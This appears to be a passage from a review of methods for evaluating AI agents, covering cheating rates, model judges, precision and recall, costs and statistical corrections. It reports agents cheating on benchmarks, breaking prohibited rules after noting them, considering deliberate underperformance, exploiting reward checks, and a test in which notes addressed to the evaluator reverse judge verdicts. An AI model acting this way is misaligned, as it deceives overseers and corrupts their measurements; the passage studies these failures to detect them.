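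Once the labels are reliable, evaluators can compare them with the outcomes. Suppose an agent gets stuck repeating a search in 50 of 200 rollouts. It succeeds in 10 of those 50 (20%) and in 90 of the other 150 (60%). The risk ratio is 0.20 / 0.60, so the agent is a third as likely to succeed when it repeats a search. This doesn't show that repetition causes failure, because difficult tasks could cause both. To find out, developers could stop the agent from repeating searches and run the same tasks again.

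### Objections to log analysis

Many of the problems above can be repaired by fixing the scoring bug or installing the missing software, so one objection is that developers should just build better benchmarks. Kirgis and colleagues reply that designers can't foresee everything an agent will do, particularly on long tasks. Someone also usually has to read the logs to discover what needs repairing.

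How an agent succeeds on a benchmark matters because the benchmark is supposed to predict what will happen elsewhere, and a success that depended on a quirk of the test may not happen again. The objection that an unexpected route to success is still a success is reasonable when the result is all the user wants.

The most practical objection is that log analysis replaces one unreliable grader with another. Models have to read very long logs, and someone has to check their findings. Kirgis and colleagues answer that recognising one behaviour is much easier than doing the whole task, and that reading existing logs costs less than running more tests. The precision figures partly support this reply. A model can greatly reduce how much people have to read, but its unchecked flags would have made τ-bench look considerably more faulty than it was.

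### Pass rate and solve rate

Checklists can also separate legitimate passes from those an agent got by cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, July 2026), an audit of 22 models, found an average pass rate of 41.5%. The average solve rate, which counts only tasks passed with no sign of cheating, was 26.1%.

How often agents cheat varies widely between models. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* showed that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in an average of 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios. The highest rate reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

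Subtracting an agent's cheating rate from its pass rate can understate its solve rate, because agents sometimes cheat on a task and still fail it. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, passes 50 and cheats on 25, including 15 of the passes. It passed 35 tasks without cheating, so its solve rate is 35%, but subtracting the cheating rate from the pass rate would give 25%.

The solve rate may understate the agent's honest ability because it counts every cheated pass as a failure, and the agent might have solved some of those tasks legitimately. If it could have solved 10 of the 15 tasks it passed by cheating, its honest success rate would be 45%. Removing all 25 cheated runs gives 35 out of 75, or about 47%, but this assumes that the agent cheats equally often on easy and hard tasks. Rerunning the affected tasks with cheating made impossible is a better way to measure its honest ability.

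Undetected cheating inflates the solve rate. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or breaks an explicit rule. Its monitor, a second model, reads each trajectory and labels both the whole run and individual actions. The institute adjusted the monitor to reduce false alarms and tested it on cases that people had found, but still treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each successful case of cheating it reported, and likewise warns that its tool may have missed others.

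Testing a monitor on cases that people have already found can make it look better than it is, since the cases people find tend to be the obvious ones. Reading a random sample of unflagged rollouts avoids this, but people have to read many of them to rule out rare events. If they read 100 and find no cheating, the true rate among unflagged rollouts could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean about 60 missed cases in a set of 2,000.

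### How a checklist can mislead

A checklist covers only the behaviours its writers foresaw. Benchmarks have the same limit, and Knott and colleagues say that even a perfect score on their tests would not prove an agent robust, because the tests cannot cover every situation. But evaluators who keep the logs can search them again when someone notices a new problem. They can also ask reviewers to note anything odd that isn't on the checklist, and read some rollouts without it.

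An agent can also pass a check without doing the task. *BEDD* includes recordings of people playing, and it counts a recording as a success if the player ended the game deliberately instead of dying or running out of time. By that measure, 98% of the recordings of the waterfall task succeeded. This is a sensible shortcut for experienced players who had been told what to build, but an agent that pressed the Escape key to end the game straight away would also pass.

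The same paper suggests counting movement and right-clicks, which place blocks, as rough signs of progress. An agent that places no blocks has not built a house, but one that places 180 may have built something else, such as a wall across the village. Milani and colleagues warn against training agents on these counts because agents can easily exploit them.

Milestones can also be easy to reach. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), a paper on Google DeepMind's robot models, reports progress scores beside success rates for six difficult tasks. On five of them, every method tested made some progress, so completing an early step did little to show which ones could finish the task.

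An agent's written reasoning is the least reliable evidence for what it did. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions in UK AISI's tests and then carried them out anyway. A reviewer could correctly mark "recognised the rule" for such a run, but that mark would not show that the model obeyed it. Kirgis and colleagues cite the opposite case, in which OpenAI's o3 considered deliberately doing badly on a test and then answered honestly.

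Asking the agent afterwards doesn't solve the problem. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that models in the UK tests called their own cheating wrong less than half the time. An agent's reasoning can still show that it considered breaking a rule, which its actions might not reveal. Evaluators should record that separately, and judge from the agent's actions and their effects whether it broke the rule.

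## Language and vision models as judges

A model can mark the items of a rubric or checklist, but evaluators often ask it the broader question of whether the agent did the task. A model judge can answer this for thousands of runs that no program can check and nobody has time to watch. Some judges agree with people nearly as well as people agree with each other, while others do little better than guessing.

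### From trajectory to verdict

Suppose a phone agent has to set an alarm for 7 a.m. and delete the one for 6 a.m. The evaluators first decide whether to show the judge the last screenshot, all the screenshots, a text list of the agent's actions, the agent's written reasoning, or some combination. The last screenshot might be enough if it shows the list of alarms, but it might show only the phone's home screen because the agent closed the app when it finished.

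The evaluators then write the judge's prompt. Some prompts ask only whether the agent succeeded, while others tell the judge to list the necessary subgoals and check each one. AgentRewardBench (Lù et al., 2025), a test of judges for web agents, uses questions about whether the agent succeeded, whether it caused side effects, how efficiently it acted and whether it repeated itself.

Evaluators have to turn a judge's answer into a verdict. A judge may reply yes or no, or it may give a probability of success, which counts as a pass if it is above a threshold such as 0.5. When judges give scores instead, a coarse scale can leave many answers tied. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, asked judges to score 16 answers to the same question and pick the best. On average, 10 to 15 answers tied for first place when scores ran from 1 to 6, compared with two to four when they ran from 1 to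 100.

Finally, evaluators compare the verdicts with human labels for the same runs. They can use the error rates and kappa described earlier, but papers on judges more often report precision and recall.

### Precision and recall

For a judge of success, precision is the share of the runs it passed that really succeeded. Recall is the share of real successes that it passed, which is another name for the true positive rate. Precision depends on the agent's true success rate s as well as on the judge:

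precision = s·TPR / (s·TPR + (1 − s)·FPR)

The bottom of the fraction is the observed pass rate. When successes are rare, the false passes can easily outnumber them.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) shows how much this matters. Wang, Gu and colleagues ran six judging methods with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini on 931 runs by phone agents, 53% of which people judged successful. They counted a run as a pass if enough of the six methods judged it successful. The last two columns of the table show the results when the same error rates are applied to an agent that succeeds only 10% of the time.

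| Votes needed | Recall | False positive rate | Precision on the test set | Precision at 10% success | Pass rate at 10% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 93.3% | 11.6% | 90.0% | 47% | 20% |
| 5 of 6 | 67.4% | 3.9% | 95.1% | 66% | 10% |

With three votes, accuracy falls only from 91% on the test set to 89% for the weak agent. But more than half of that agent's passes would be false, and its reported success rate would be double the true rate.

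With five votes, the weak agent's measured pass rate is correct because the errors cancel. About a third of its passes are false, and the judges miss about a third of its successes. These calculations assume that the judges' error rates are the same on harder tasks, which may not be true.

Many papers combine the two measures into F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). F1 also depends on the success rate. A judge that passes every run has an F1 of 67% if half the runs succeed and 18% if a tenth do.

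### Phone agents

The 931 runs come from four agents that attempted 289 tasks in 59 Android apps. Nine graduate students labelled the runs, with two to four judging each one. Pairs of students agreed on 88.4% of the labels, and they discussed disagreements until they settled on a verdict.

Wang and colleagues took five judging methods from existing benchmarks and wrote a simple one as a baseline. The table gives the accuracy of each method with five models.

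| Method and what the judge sees | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | GLM-4.6V | GPT-5 mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidArena: text list of actions and screen elements | 79.0% | 87.7% | 83.9% | 88.2% | 84.6% |
| A3, final state: last screenshot and its screen elements | 78.4% | 83.8% | 78.1% | 76.4% | 81.5% |
| A3, essential states: screenshots checked against subgoals | 81.3% | 83.7% | 81.9% | 78.1% | 80.0% |
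| SPA-Bench: all screenshots, with taps marked | 84.7% | 89.8% | 82.2% | 90.6% | 80.1% |
| AgentRewardBench: last screenshot, screen elements, summary of steps | 87.2% | 89.3% | 86.1% | 82.8% | 84.9% |
| Simple baseline: actions and up to 48 screenshots | 86.0% | 90.9% | 84.9% | 90.8% | 85.7% |

The baseline was significantly more accurate than the other methods in 15 of 25 comparisons and significantly less accurate in none, so elaborate procedures did little to improve accuracy here. If we exclude the two A3 methods, which were the weakest, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of method.

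The best judge's accuracy of 90.9% isn't comparable to the students' agreement rate of 88.4%. Two students disagree if either makes a mistake, whereas the judge only had to match a label that several students had already discussed. If the students made independent mistakes, an agreement rate of 88.4% would mean each was right about 94% of the time. By that estimate, a student made about 6 mistakes per 100 runs, compared with about 9 for the best judge.

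Its errors had little effect on the ranking. Across 24 combinations of agent and benchmark, the success rates it assigned had a rank correlation of 0.97 with those from human labels. Some combinations were probably easy to rank because the benchmarks differ in difficulty. Even so, the choice of judge could move a result by up to 13 places.

Among the 30 judges, those with higher F1 generally ranked agents better (correlation 0.90), but precision was uncorrelated with ranking quality (0.00). A strict judge can have high precision but miss many successes, and it may miss more of one agent's successes than another's.

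### Web agents

AgentRewardBench contains 1,302 trajectories from five web benchmarks, labeled by experts. Subramanian re-tested judges on 292 of them, 32% of which were successes. The judges received the goal, the final page as text, and each step's web address, action and shortened reasoning, but no screenshots.

Four of the judges were generative models, which write out their answers: Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-5.6 with and without reasoning. Their precision was 77% to 89%, but their recall was only 35% to 65%. These ranges imply that each judge would have reported a success rate between about 13% and 27%, when the true rate was 32%.

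Some of this strictness comes from the threshold. Kev-4B, a small model that returns probabilities without writing text, had 88.0% recall and 65.3% precision at a threshold of 0.5. Its F1 of 75.0% was higher than any generative judge's. But when Subramanian raised the threshold until Kev-4B matched the 81.8% precision of GPT-5.6 with reasoning, Kev-4B's recall fell to 29.3%.

The AUROC gives a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Kev-4B had an AUROC of 0.887 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.933, so Opus was better at distinguishing successes from failures despite its lower F1. Evaluators who need to identify more of the successes could lower the threshold for Opus instead of switching to another judge.

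All the judges were poor at detecting side effects. The generative judges had an F1 of 27% to 34%, and the best of the other models reached about 35%. These figures are rough because only 19 runs had side effects. A judge that flagged 21 runs and caught six of the 19 would have an F1 of 30%.

The same generative judges scored 84% to 90% at recognising unnecessary repetition. Repeated actions are visible in a list of steps, but to notice a side effect, a judge has to know what should have stayed the same, and the final page often doesn't show it.

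### Finding the right error for the wrong reason

Developers also read judges' explanations to find out what to fix. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) asked three experienced data scientists to check errors that judges had flagged in customer-service and data-analysis runs. The judges had examined each step without seeing later ones, while the data scientists could read the whole run.

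About 88% of the strongest judge's flags identified a real error, but only about 65% of all its flags did so with a sound explanation. Roughly a quarter of its correct flags could therefore lead a developer to work on the wrong problem. For example, a judge might correctly flag a refund but cite a rule that doesn't apply.

The data scientists agreed fairly well with each other on the 15 runs they all reviewed. They looked only at errors that a judge had flagged, so the study doesn't show how many errors the judges missed.

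### Reading the transcript or inspecting the environment

If an agent writes that it has saved a file, a judge with only the transcript may have to accept the claim, but one with tools can check whether the file is in the folder.

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared these two kinds of judge on 516 trajectories from 155 tasks. The tasks involved web research, files and databases, and office software. For the web research tasks, the judge could search the web to check the agent's answers. For the other tasks, the researchers replayed the agent's actions to recreate the final state, which the judge could then examine.

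Tools raised GPT-5 mini's average F1 from 59.0% to 72.4% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5% to 77.3%. GPT-5 mini gained the most on PowerPoint tasks, where its F1 rose from 45% to 76%, and gained less than two points on database tasks.

A better model can help as much as tools do. Gemini 3 Pro reached 75.1% with transcripts alone, ahead of GPT-5 mini with tools. More reasoning wasn't a reliable substitute for a better model or tools. With tools, GPT-5 mini's score rose from the low to the medium reasoning setting, then dropped at the high setting.

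The F1 scores make some of these judges look better than they are. The researchers kept roughly equal numbers of successes and failures on the file and database tasks, so a judge that passed every attempt would score about 67%. GPT-5 mini with tools scored 67.5% on the file tasks and 67.3% on the database tasks. It may still have been more useful than such a judge, because F1 doesn't count correctly rejected failures, but these two scores alone don't show that it was.

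Inspection also requires an environment that evaluators can restore. Shi and colleagues left out office tasks whose screens behaved unpredictably and research tasks whose answers changed quickly. Evaluators can't replay an agent's real purchase to let a judge inspect the environment, but they may be able to check the order in the shop's records.

Some benchmarks use both a program and models to judge a run. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that use tools and images. A program compares the final state with the expected changes, and a model judges the agent's conduct. Another model judge checks whether the simulated user behaved sensibly, because a confused user can cause an agent to fail.

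### Robot attempts

Models that judge robots usually have only video and the instruction. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 vision-language models on 2,197 attempts from 14 independently collected sources, 12 with real robots and two in simulation. Five of the models had been trained specifically to detect robot failures. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally rather than being staged or created by editing.

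The best model overall, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77, where 0.50 is chance. It was therefore wrong about a quarter of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 0.60 to 0.90 depending on the source:

| Source | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 31B | Average of all 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| REASSEMBLE: fitting parts on an assembly board | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| RH20T: many skills, with people controlling the robots | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
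| RoboArena: tasks chosen by evaluators | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| PhAIL: moving items between bins | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| RoboFAC: staged mistakes | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.72 |

A developer who tested these judges on only one source could easily choose the worse judge for another. Gemini leads Gemma by 22 points on PhAIL but trails it by 11 on RH20T. The PhAIL figures are less certain because the sample includes only 13 successes.

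The difference seems to depend on what a judge must see. The models did well when they could judge success by which object had moved, but badly when success depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. The visual evidence of contact may occupy a few dozen pixels.

All five specially trained models scored below the general-purpose models they were built from, although two of the differences were negligible. One of the five, Guardian, had the highest score of all (0.85) on data that its own developers had released, but it scored 0.50 on PhAIL.

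An unbalanced test can hide a judge's bias toward one answer. RoboFAC-7B has a published accuracy of 80.6%, but 79.7% of the attempts in that test were failures, so it could have earned almost all of that score by answering "failure" every time. On a balanced sample from the same source, it labeled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures, which gave it a balanced accuracy of 0.53.

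### Why judges go wrong

The simplest cause of judging errors is missing evidence. Judges of phone tasks were 2.4 to 7.0 points less accurate when they saw only the final screenshot than when they saw up to 48 screenshots. Wang and colleagues examined the runs that at least four of the five borrowed methods misjudged with GPT-5 mini. The most common cause was reliance on the final screen when an earlier one showed the task being done. The judge in the BIRD robot study also made errors when the decisive part of the scene was hidden from the camera.

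More images don't always improve accuracy. With the same total number of pixels, 192 tiny screenshots gave lower accuracy than 48 larger ones. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini mark the part of the scene that would decide the outcome, then judge a recording cropped to that area. This corrected 223 verdicts but introduced 160 errors, raising accuracy by an average of 2.3 points. Accuracy rose by almost 11 points on one simulated source and fell by 4.5 on PhAIL.

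Another possible cause is that a judge relies on the agent's own account. An agent that writes "the 6 a.m. alarm is gone" gives the judge a reason to pass the run even if the agent's tap missed the button. But in the phone study, adding the agent's reasoning to three screenshots raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 87.3% to 88.9% and made no difference to Qwen's. Those judges could check the account against the screenshots, while a judge of web agents that gets no screenshots has less to check it against.

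Text written to influence the judge is an extreme version of this problem. Subramanian took pairs of chatbot answers that judges had ranked correctly and, in the worse answer, inserted a note addressed to the evaluator. The note reversed at most 2.3% of the correct verdicts for the two Claude models and GPT-5.6, but 49.0% for Mercury-Decide and 77.3% for a small Qwen model. Results may differ for agents' transcripts, but evaluators can test their own judge the same way by adding such a note to failed runs.

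Leniency varies between models as well. Of the 48 phone runs that were hardest for GPT-5 mini to judge, 30 were successes that it wrongly failed. Of the 78 that were hardest for Qwen, 71 were failures that it wrongly passed, often because it ignored a condition such as "nearest" or accepted half-finished work. Evaluators can't infer from one model's results whether another will be lenient or strict.

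On robot videos, Gemma tended to pass attempts when the evidence was unclear. In one video, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl was empty in every later frame. Gemma wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside the bowl and passed the attempt. The researchers read only a small share of the errors and don't present this tendency as a measured rate. Gemma's reasoning was longer on average when its verdict was wrong (1,868 characters) than when it was right (1,464).

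The wording of a judge's prompt can shift every score. *CogEvol* (2026) describes using model judges to grade slides and interactive web pages that models write for lessons. The models that write them produce each page in one go, so they aren't agents in the usual sense. With a prompt that didn't explain what each score meant, the judge gave one model's pages an average of 4.88 out of 5 for scientific correctness. After the developers added descriptions of the scores, the average for the same pages fell to 3.54. On a separate set of 128 pages, the judges' rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.67 to 0.74.

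Even after this change, the automatic scores averaged 0.54 on the 128 pages, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human ratings averaged 0.25. The automatic score also includes measured checks, such as whether a page's controls respond, so the judges aren't responsible for the whole gap. The paper attributes the gap to the human rater giving low scores more often. The full score ranked the pages fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.75, but it was a poor guide to whether people would consider a particular page good.

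Judges that compare two attempts can also be influenced by the order in which they see them. In Subramanian's tests on chatbot answers, swapping the order changed 29% of Claude Haiku 5.5's verdicts but only 1.4% of those from GPT-5.6 with reasoning. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results reduces this effect.

### The case for model judges

The usual alternative to a model judge is a program, which can also be wrong. On the runs from AndroidWorld, one of the six phone benchmarks, the built-in checker agreed with the human labels 94.6% of the time and the simple judge with GPT-5 mini 92.2% of the time. The checker's passes were more reliable (98.6% precision compared with 86.9%), but the judge recognised more of the real successes (93.6% recall compared with 87.2%) and needed no new code for each task.

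The best judges in iPrefBench and OSWorld-Pro, described earlier, also agreed closely with people on whether an agent had completed a task or subgoal. These judges applied detailed criteria that people had written or checked, which probably made judging easier.

A reference answer can also help a judge. In Subramanian's tests, a decision model called Jev chose the better of two chatbot answers 82.3% of the time on a set of questions that mostly test correctness. When it could compare each answer with one written by GPT-5.6, its accuracy rose to 91.4%. On a more varied set, adding the reference lowered its accuracy from 81.7% to 75.4%, so a reference is most useful when a question has one right answer.

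Wang and colleagues tested two judges and found no sign that they favoured agents built on models from their own family, which is a common worry. GPT-5 mini judged its own family's failures much like those of other agents, and Qwen judged its own family's more harshly.

Their results also suggest that a judge chosen on some phone benchmarks will usually work on others. For each of the six benchmarks, they picked the judge that was most accurate on the other five and tested it on that one. On average, the chosen judge was only 2.2 points less accurate than the best judge for that benchmark. The phone results are much more consistent than the robot results, perhaps because phone screens look more alike than robot workplaces and usually show what matters.

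### Training an agent on a judge's verdicts

A judge accurate enough to compare agents may also be good enough to train one. Wang and colleagues trained the same small phone agent four times on the easy AndroidWorld tasks, each time with a different source of reward. They used AndroidWorld's built-in checker to measure how often each trained agent succeeded.

| Source of reward | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Trained agent's best success rate |
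|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in checker | 94.6% | 98.6% | 87.2% | 54.6% |
| Judge with GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 86.9% | 93.6% | 45.4% |
| Judge with GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 75.6% | 42.6% |
| Judge with Qwen | 88.8% | 80.2% | 93.6% | 39.9% |

More accurate rewards produced better agents. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate judges, but the agent trained with GPT-5.2 did slightly better. This may be because false passes, which reward failure, do more harm in training than false fails. The evidence is weak, however, because the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training.

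The built-in checker graded all four agents, including the one trained on its verdicts. That agent may have learned to exploit the checker's errors as well as to do the tasks, which would exaggerate its nine-point lead. The comparison between the other three is fairer because none of them was trained on the checker's verdicts.

*CogEvol* shows that judging a trained model by the reward it was trained on can be misleading. The original reward relied on judges that looked at screenshots. Training with it produced educational games with attractive opening screens that didn't respond properly when anyone tried to play. The developers then added a program that operates each page and gives a zero to pages that don't work. By this stricter measure, the larger model's games scored 36 points lower after training with the old reward, while the screenshot judges had shown a drop of less than 10.

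A second judge from another company might also have missed this if it had seen only the same screenshots, so an independent evaluation needs different evidence as well as a different judge.

The retrained model scored 57.6 on games, compared with 18.8 for the one trained on the old reward. But the stricter score was now both the training reward and the benchmark's scoring method, so other evidence is needed to confirm the size of the improvement. When people informally tested the pages, the share that were unusable fell from six of 24 to three of 30, which could easily be chance. On EE-Eval, an outside benchmark that compares pages on computer-science topics with an expert-approved structure, the retrained model scored slightly lower than its predecessor (57.5 against 58.0), though more of its pages ran without errors (123 of 127, compared with 116). EE-Eval's pages are explanations, so its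 results may not be a good guide to performance on games.

A judge's accuracy may also change once an agent has trained on its verdicts. Wang and colleagues measured GPT-5 mini's 92.2% on runs from agents that had not been trained on its verdicts. Like the robot hand that learned to block its raters' view, a trained agent may fail in ways that its judge tends to miss. To check for this, evaluators can have people label a sample of the trained agent's runs, with access to evidence that the judge was not given, such as the app's stored data.

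## What each method costs and how to combine them

Having people label runs is expensive, so evaluators need to know how many labels they can afford and how much a cheaper grader can add. Both depend on the price of each verdict, the setup work, and how much of that setup they must repeat for each new agent.

### The price of a verdict

The BASALT judges spent 273 hours on 3,049 comparisons of Minecraft videos, or about 5.4 minutes each. Comparisons took an average of 4.9 minutes for waterfalls and 6.2 for houses, based on the hours Milani and colleagues report for each task. These times include answering detailed questions, so only choosing between the videos would probably be quicker.

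More complex work takes longer to judge. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 freelance projects, such as product designs and animations. Raters took an average of 11.4 minutes to decide whether a client would accept an agent's work, and 17.4 minutes to compare the work of two agents. If all three raters on a project took the average time, one pass or fail result required about 34 minutes of labour.

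The same projects had taken professionals an average of 28.9 hours, so judging the work took far less time than doing it. But the best agent tested completed only 2.5% of them, and raters can reject obviously bad work quickly. Judging may take longer once agents produce work that is nearly acceptable.

Detailed marking by people takes the most time. The step-by-step labels for OSWorld-Pro took at least 16 hours per run, and expert marking of a PaperBench attempt could take tens of hours. Mazeika and colleagues tried project rubrics and found they were often insufficient, because a design could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards.

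A short checklist takes much less extra work when someone has to watch the agent anyway. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had evaluators fill one in during robot trials. One agent served a pancake in only 4 of 23 trials, but the checklist showed that it had flipped the pancake every time and usually failed to pick it up afterwards.

Model judges are far cheaper than people. Wang and colleagues could judge all 305 OSWorld-Pro runs for between $9.53 and $249.60, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. The most expensive setting judged 94.1% of subgoals correctly, while one costing $15.45 judged 91.2% correctly. Running the agents cost between $0.15 and $9.56 per task, so judging a run often cost less than producing it.

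The price of judging depends heavily on how much the judge reads, because providers charge by the token. In *MCAIR* (2026), giving GPT-4o mini the full trajectory instead of the final answer raised its average use from 1,160 to 4,960 tokens. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) compares two methods that both use GPT-5 mini. On the same set of runs, one cost $2.46 and the other, which gave the model about a fifth as much text, cost $0.42. *AgentHER* (2026), which turns failed trajectories into training data, reports costs of $1.78 for 3,000 trajectories with one judge and $2.98 with two.

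| Method | Cost per verdict | Before the first verdict | For the next agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pass or fail verdict | 11.4 minutes per rater for a freelance project | Writing criteria and training raters | The same labour per verdict |
| Pairwise comparison | 5.4 minutes for Minecraft, 17.4 for freelance projects | Much the same | About 32 hours for one more BASALT agent |
| Rubric marked by experts | Tens of hours for a PaperBench attempt | Several weeks per PaperBench rubric | Marking only |
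| Checklist or step labels | At least 16 hours for an OSWorld-Pro run, much less for a short list | Choosing and testing the items | The same labour per run |
| Model judge | Under 1 cent to 82 cents for most runs, $66 for a PaperBench attempt | A prompt and human labels to test it | The same price, plus new human labels |
| Program | Almost nothing | Writing and testing the check | Almost nothing |

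The 32 hours is an estimate for a new agent that gets about 359 comparisons, the average for the 17 existing entrants. Each further agent would need more comparisons, whereas a program can grade any number of agents once it is written. If a check takes 40 hours to write and test, it uses as much labour as about 450 BASALT comparisons.

Published figures on money and time are incomplete. Papers rarely give the hours spent writing a programmatic check, and Wang and colleagues report how many hours their annotators worked but not what they were paid. *RideWay* (2026) gives no hourly rate because its annotators were salaried interns and employees. As a rough guide, Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026) write in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* that expert review in healthcare, law and finance commonly costs several dollars per case, compared with cents for a model judge. Dong and colleagues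 cite a 2024 study in which using an agent as the judge cut evaluation time from 86 hours to two.

### How many rollouts to test

Robotics researchers typically compare agents on 20 to 30 real trials each, according to a study cited by Navasardyan and colleagues. That is far too few to detect a modest difference. For two agents with true success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of rollouts needed per agent is about

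n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the agents are equally good. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real (80% power). Telling 50% from 60% takes 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 rollouts per agent. With 25 per agent, the chance of detecting that difference is only about 11%.

Halving the difference between two agents' rates roughly quadruples the number of rollouts needed to detect it. Telling 50% from 70% takes about 91 rollouts per agent, while telling 50% from 55% takes about 1,560.

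Running both agents from the same starting conditions can reduce these numbers. If the agents both succeed or both fail on 80% of the starts, about 150 starts are enough to tell a 50% success rate from a 60% one, because the starts where they get the same result add no noise to the comparison.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues show why a success rate should be reported with the number of trials. One of their pancake agents succeeded in 15 of 18 trials (83%) and another in 11 of 17 (65%). They estimated an 11% chance that the second agent was actually better. With the same percentages and ten times as many trials, there would be almost no doubt that the first was better.

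A small test can still show what to fix. In another of their experiments, one agent put an energy bar on a tray in 13 of 20 trials and a second did so in 14 of 20, which is almost no evidence about which agent is better. But when the first agent failed, it was mostly because it didn't grasp the bar or dropped it, while the second grasped the bar every time and sometimes put it in the wrong place.

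Extra ratings of the same rollouts are a poor substitute for more rollouts. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, and each rater misjudges 10% of successes and 10% of failures. If evaluators correct for those known error rates, the standard error of the estimated success rate is:

| Rollouts | Ratings of each | Total ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 8.8 points |
| 50 | 3 | 150 | 7.7 points |
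| 50 | 1, by a perfect rater | 50 | 7.1 points |
| 150 | 1 | 150 | 5.1 points |

Even with perfect ratings, the result still depends partly on which 50 rollouts the evaluators happened to record. Extra ratings make more sense when recording a rollout takes much more time or money than rating one, as it may with a real robot.

Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so a thousand rollouts from 50 tasks provide less information about other tasks than a thousand rollouts each from a different task. Merad and colleagues point out that treating such related cases as independent makes the margin of error too small.

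### Correcting for the judge's error rates

A small set of human labels can correct the scores of a cheaper grader. One way is to solve the earlier formula for the observed pass rate q:

s = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If a judge passes 48% of an agent's rollouts, with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.20, the corrected success rate is 0.28 / 0.70 = 0.40. If the FPR is actually 0.25, the corrected rate is 0.23 / 0.65, or about 0.35. A five-point error in the FPR changes the corrected rate by almost five points.

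Evaluators have to estimate both error rates from labels, so the margin of error must include that uncertainty too. Lee and colleagues use this approximation:

variance of s ≈ [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − s)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + s²·TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

Here n is the number of rollouts that only the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of failures and successes that people labelled. Grading more rollouts with the judge shrinks only the n term. Dividing by (TPR − FPR)² magnifies all three terms, so the estimate becomes useless as the judge gets closer to random guessing.

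Suppose people label 200 of 1,000 rollouts and find 80 successes, while the judge alone grades the other 800. With the error rates above, the corrected score has a 95% margin of about ±8.7 points. Using only the 200 human labels gives ±6.8 points, so the corrected score is less precise here. Even if the judge graded unlimited rollouts, the corrected score's margin would only fall to about ±7.2 points.

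Lee and colleagues worked out when this correction beats human labels alone. A judge that is equally accurate on successes and failures must be right at least 85% of the time, and at 85% it helps only for agents that succeed about half the time. None of the seven judges they tested on votes between chatbot answers was good enough, but GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on an easier chatbot benchmark.

Their adjusted interval adds small-sample corrections to this formula. On the chatbot votes, the adjusted 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide. In simulations, intervals that treated the judge's raw score as correct almost never contained the true rate.

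### Adding the average difference

The other correction, which doesn't need the two error rates, takes the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled rollouts and adds the average difference between the human and judge verdicts on the labelled ones. In the example, the judge passes 48% of the 800 unlabelled rollouts. Of the 200 labelled rollouts, the judge passes 96 and people pass 80. The average difference is −16 / 200, or −8 points, so the estimate is again 40%.

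This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference. A refined version called PPI++ adds a weight λ that controls how much the judge counts:

s = human pass rate on labelled rollouts + λ × (judge's pass rate on unlabelled rollouts − judge's pass rate on labelled rollouts)

With λ = 1 this is the basic method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. Software chooses the λ that gives the narrowest interval, so with enough labels a bad judge does little harm. In the example, the basic method has a margin of ±6.4 points, and the best λ, about 0.54, reduces it to ±5.4. Reaching that margin without the judge would take about 320 human labels.

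Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, the basic difference method is always more precise than inverting the pass rate. For pass or fail verdicts, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any method can be with the same data and no further assumptions.

The gain still depends on how well the judge's verdicts correlate with the human ones. If the correlation is ρ, each randomly chosen label is worth at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) ordinary labels, however many rollouts the judge grades. That limit is about 1.6 for a correlation of 0.6 and about 5.3 for 0.9.

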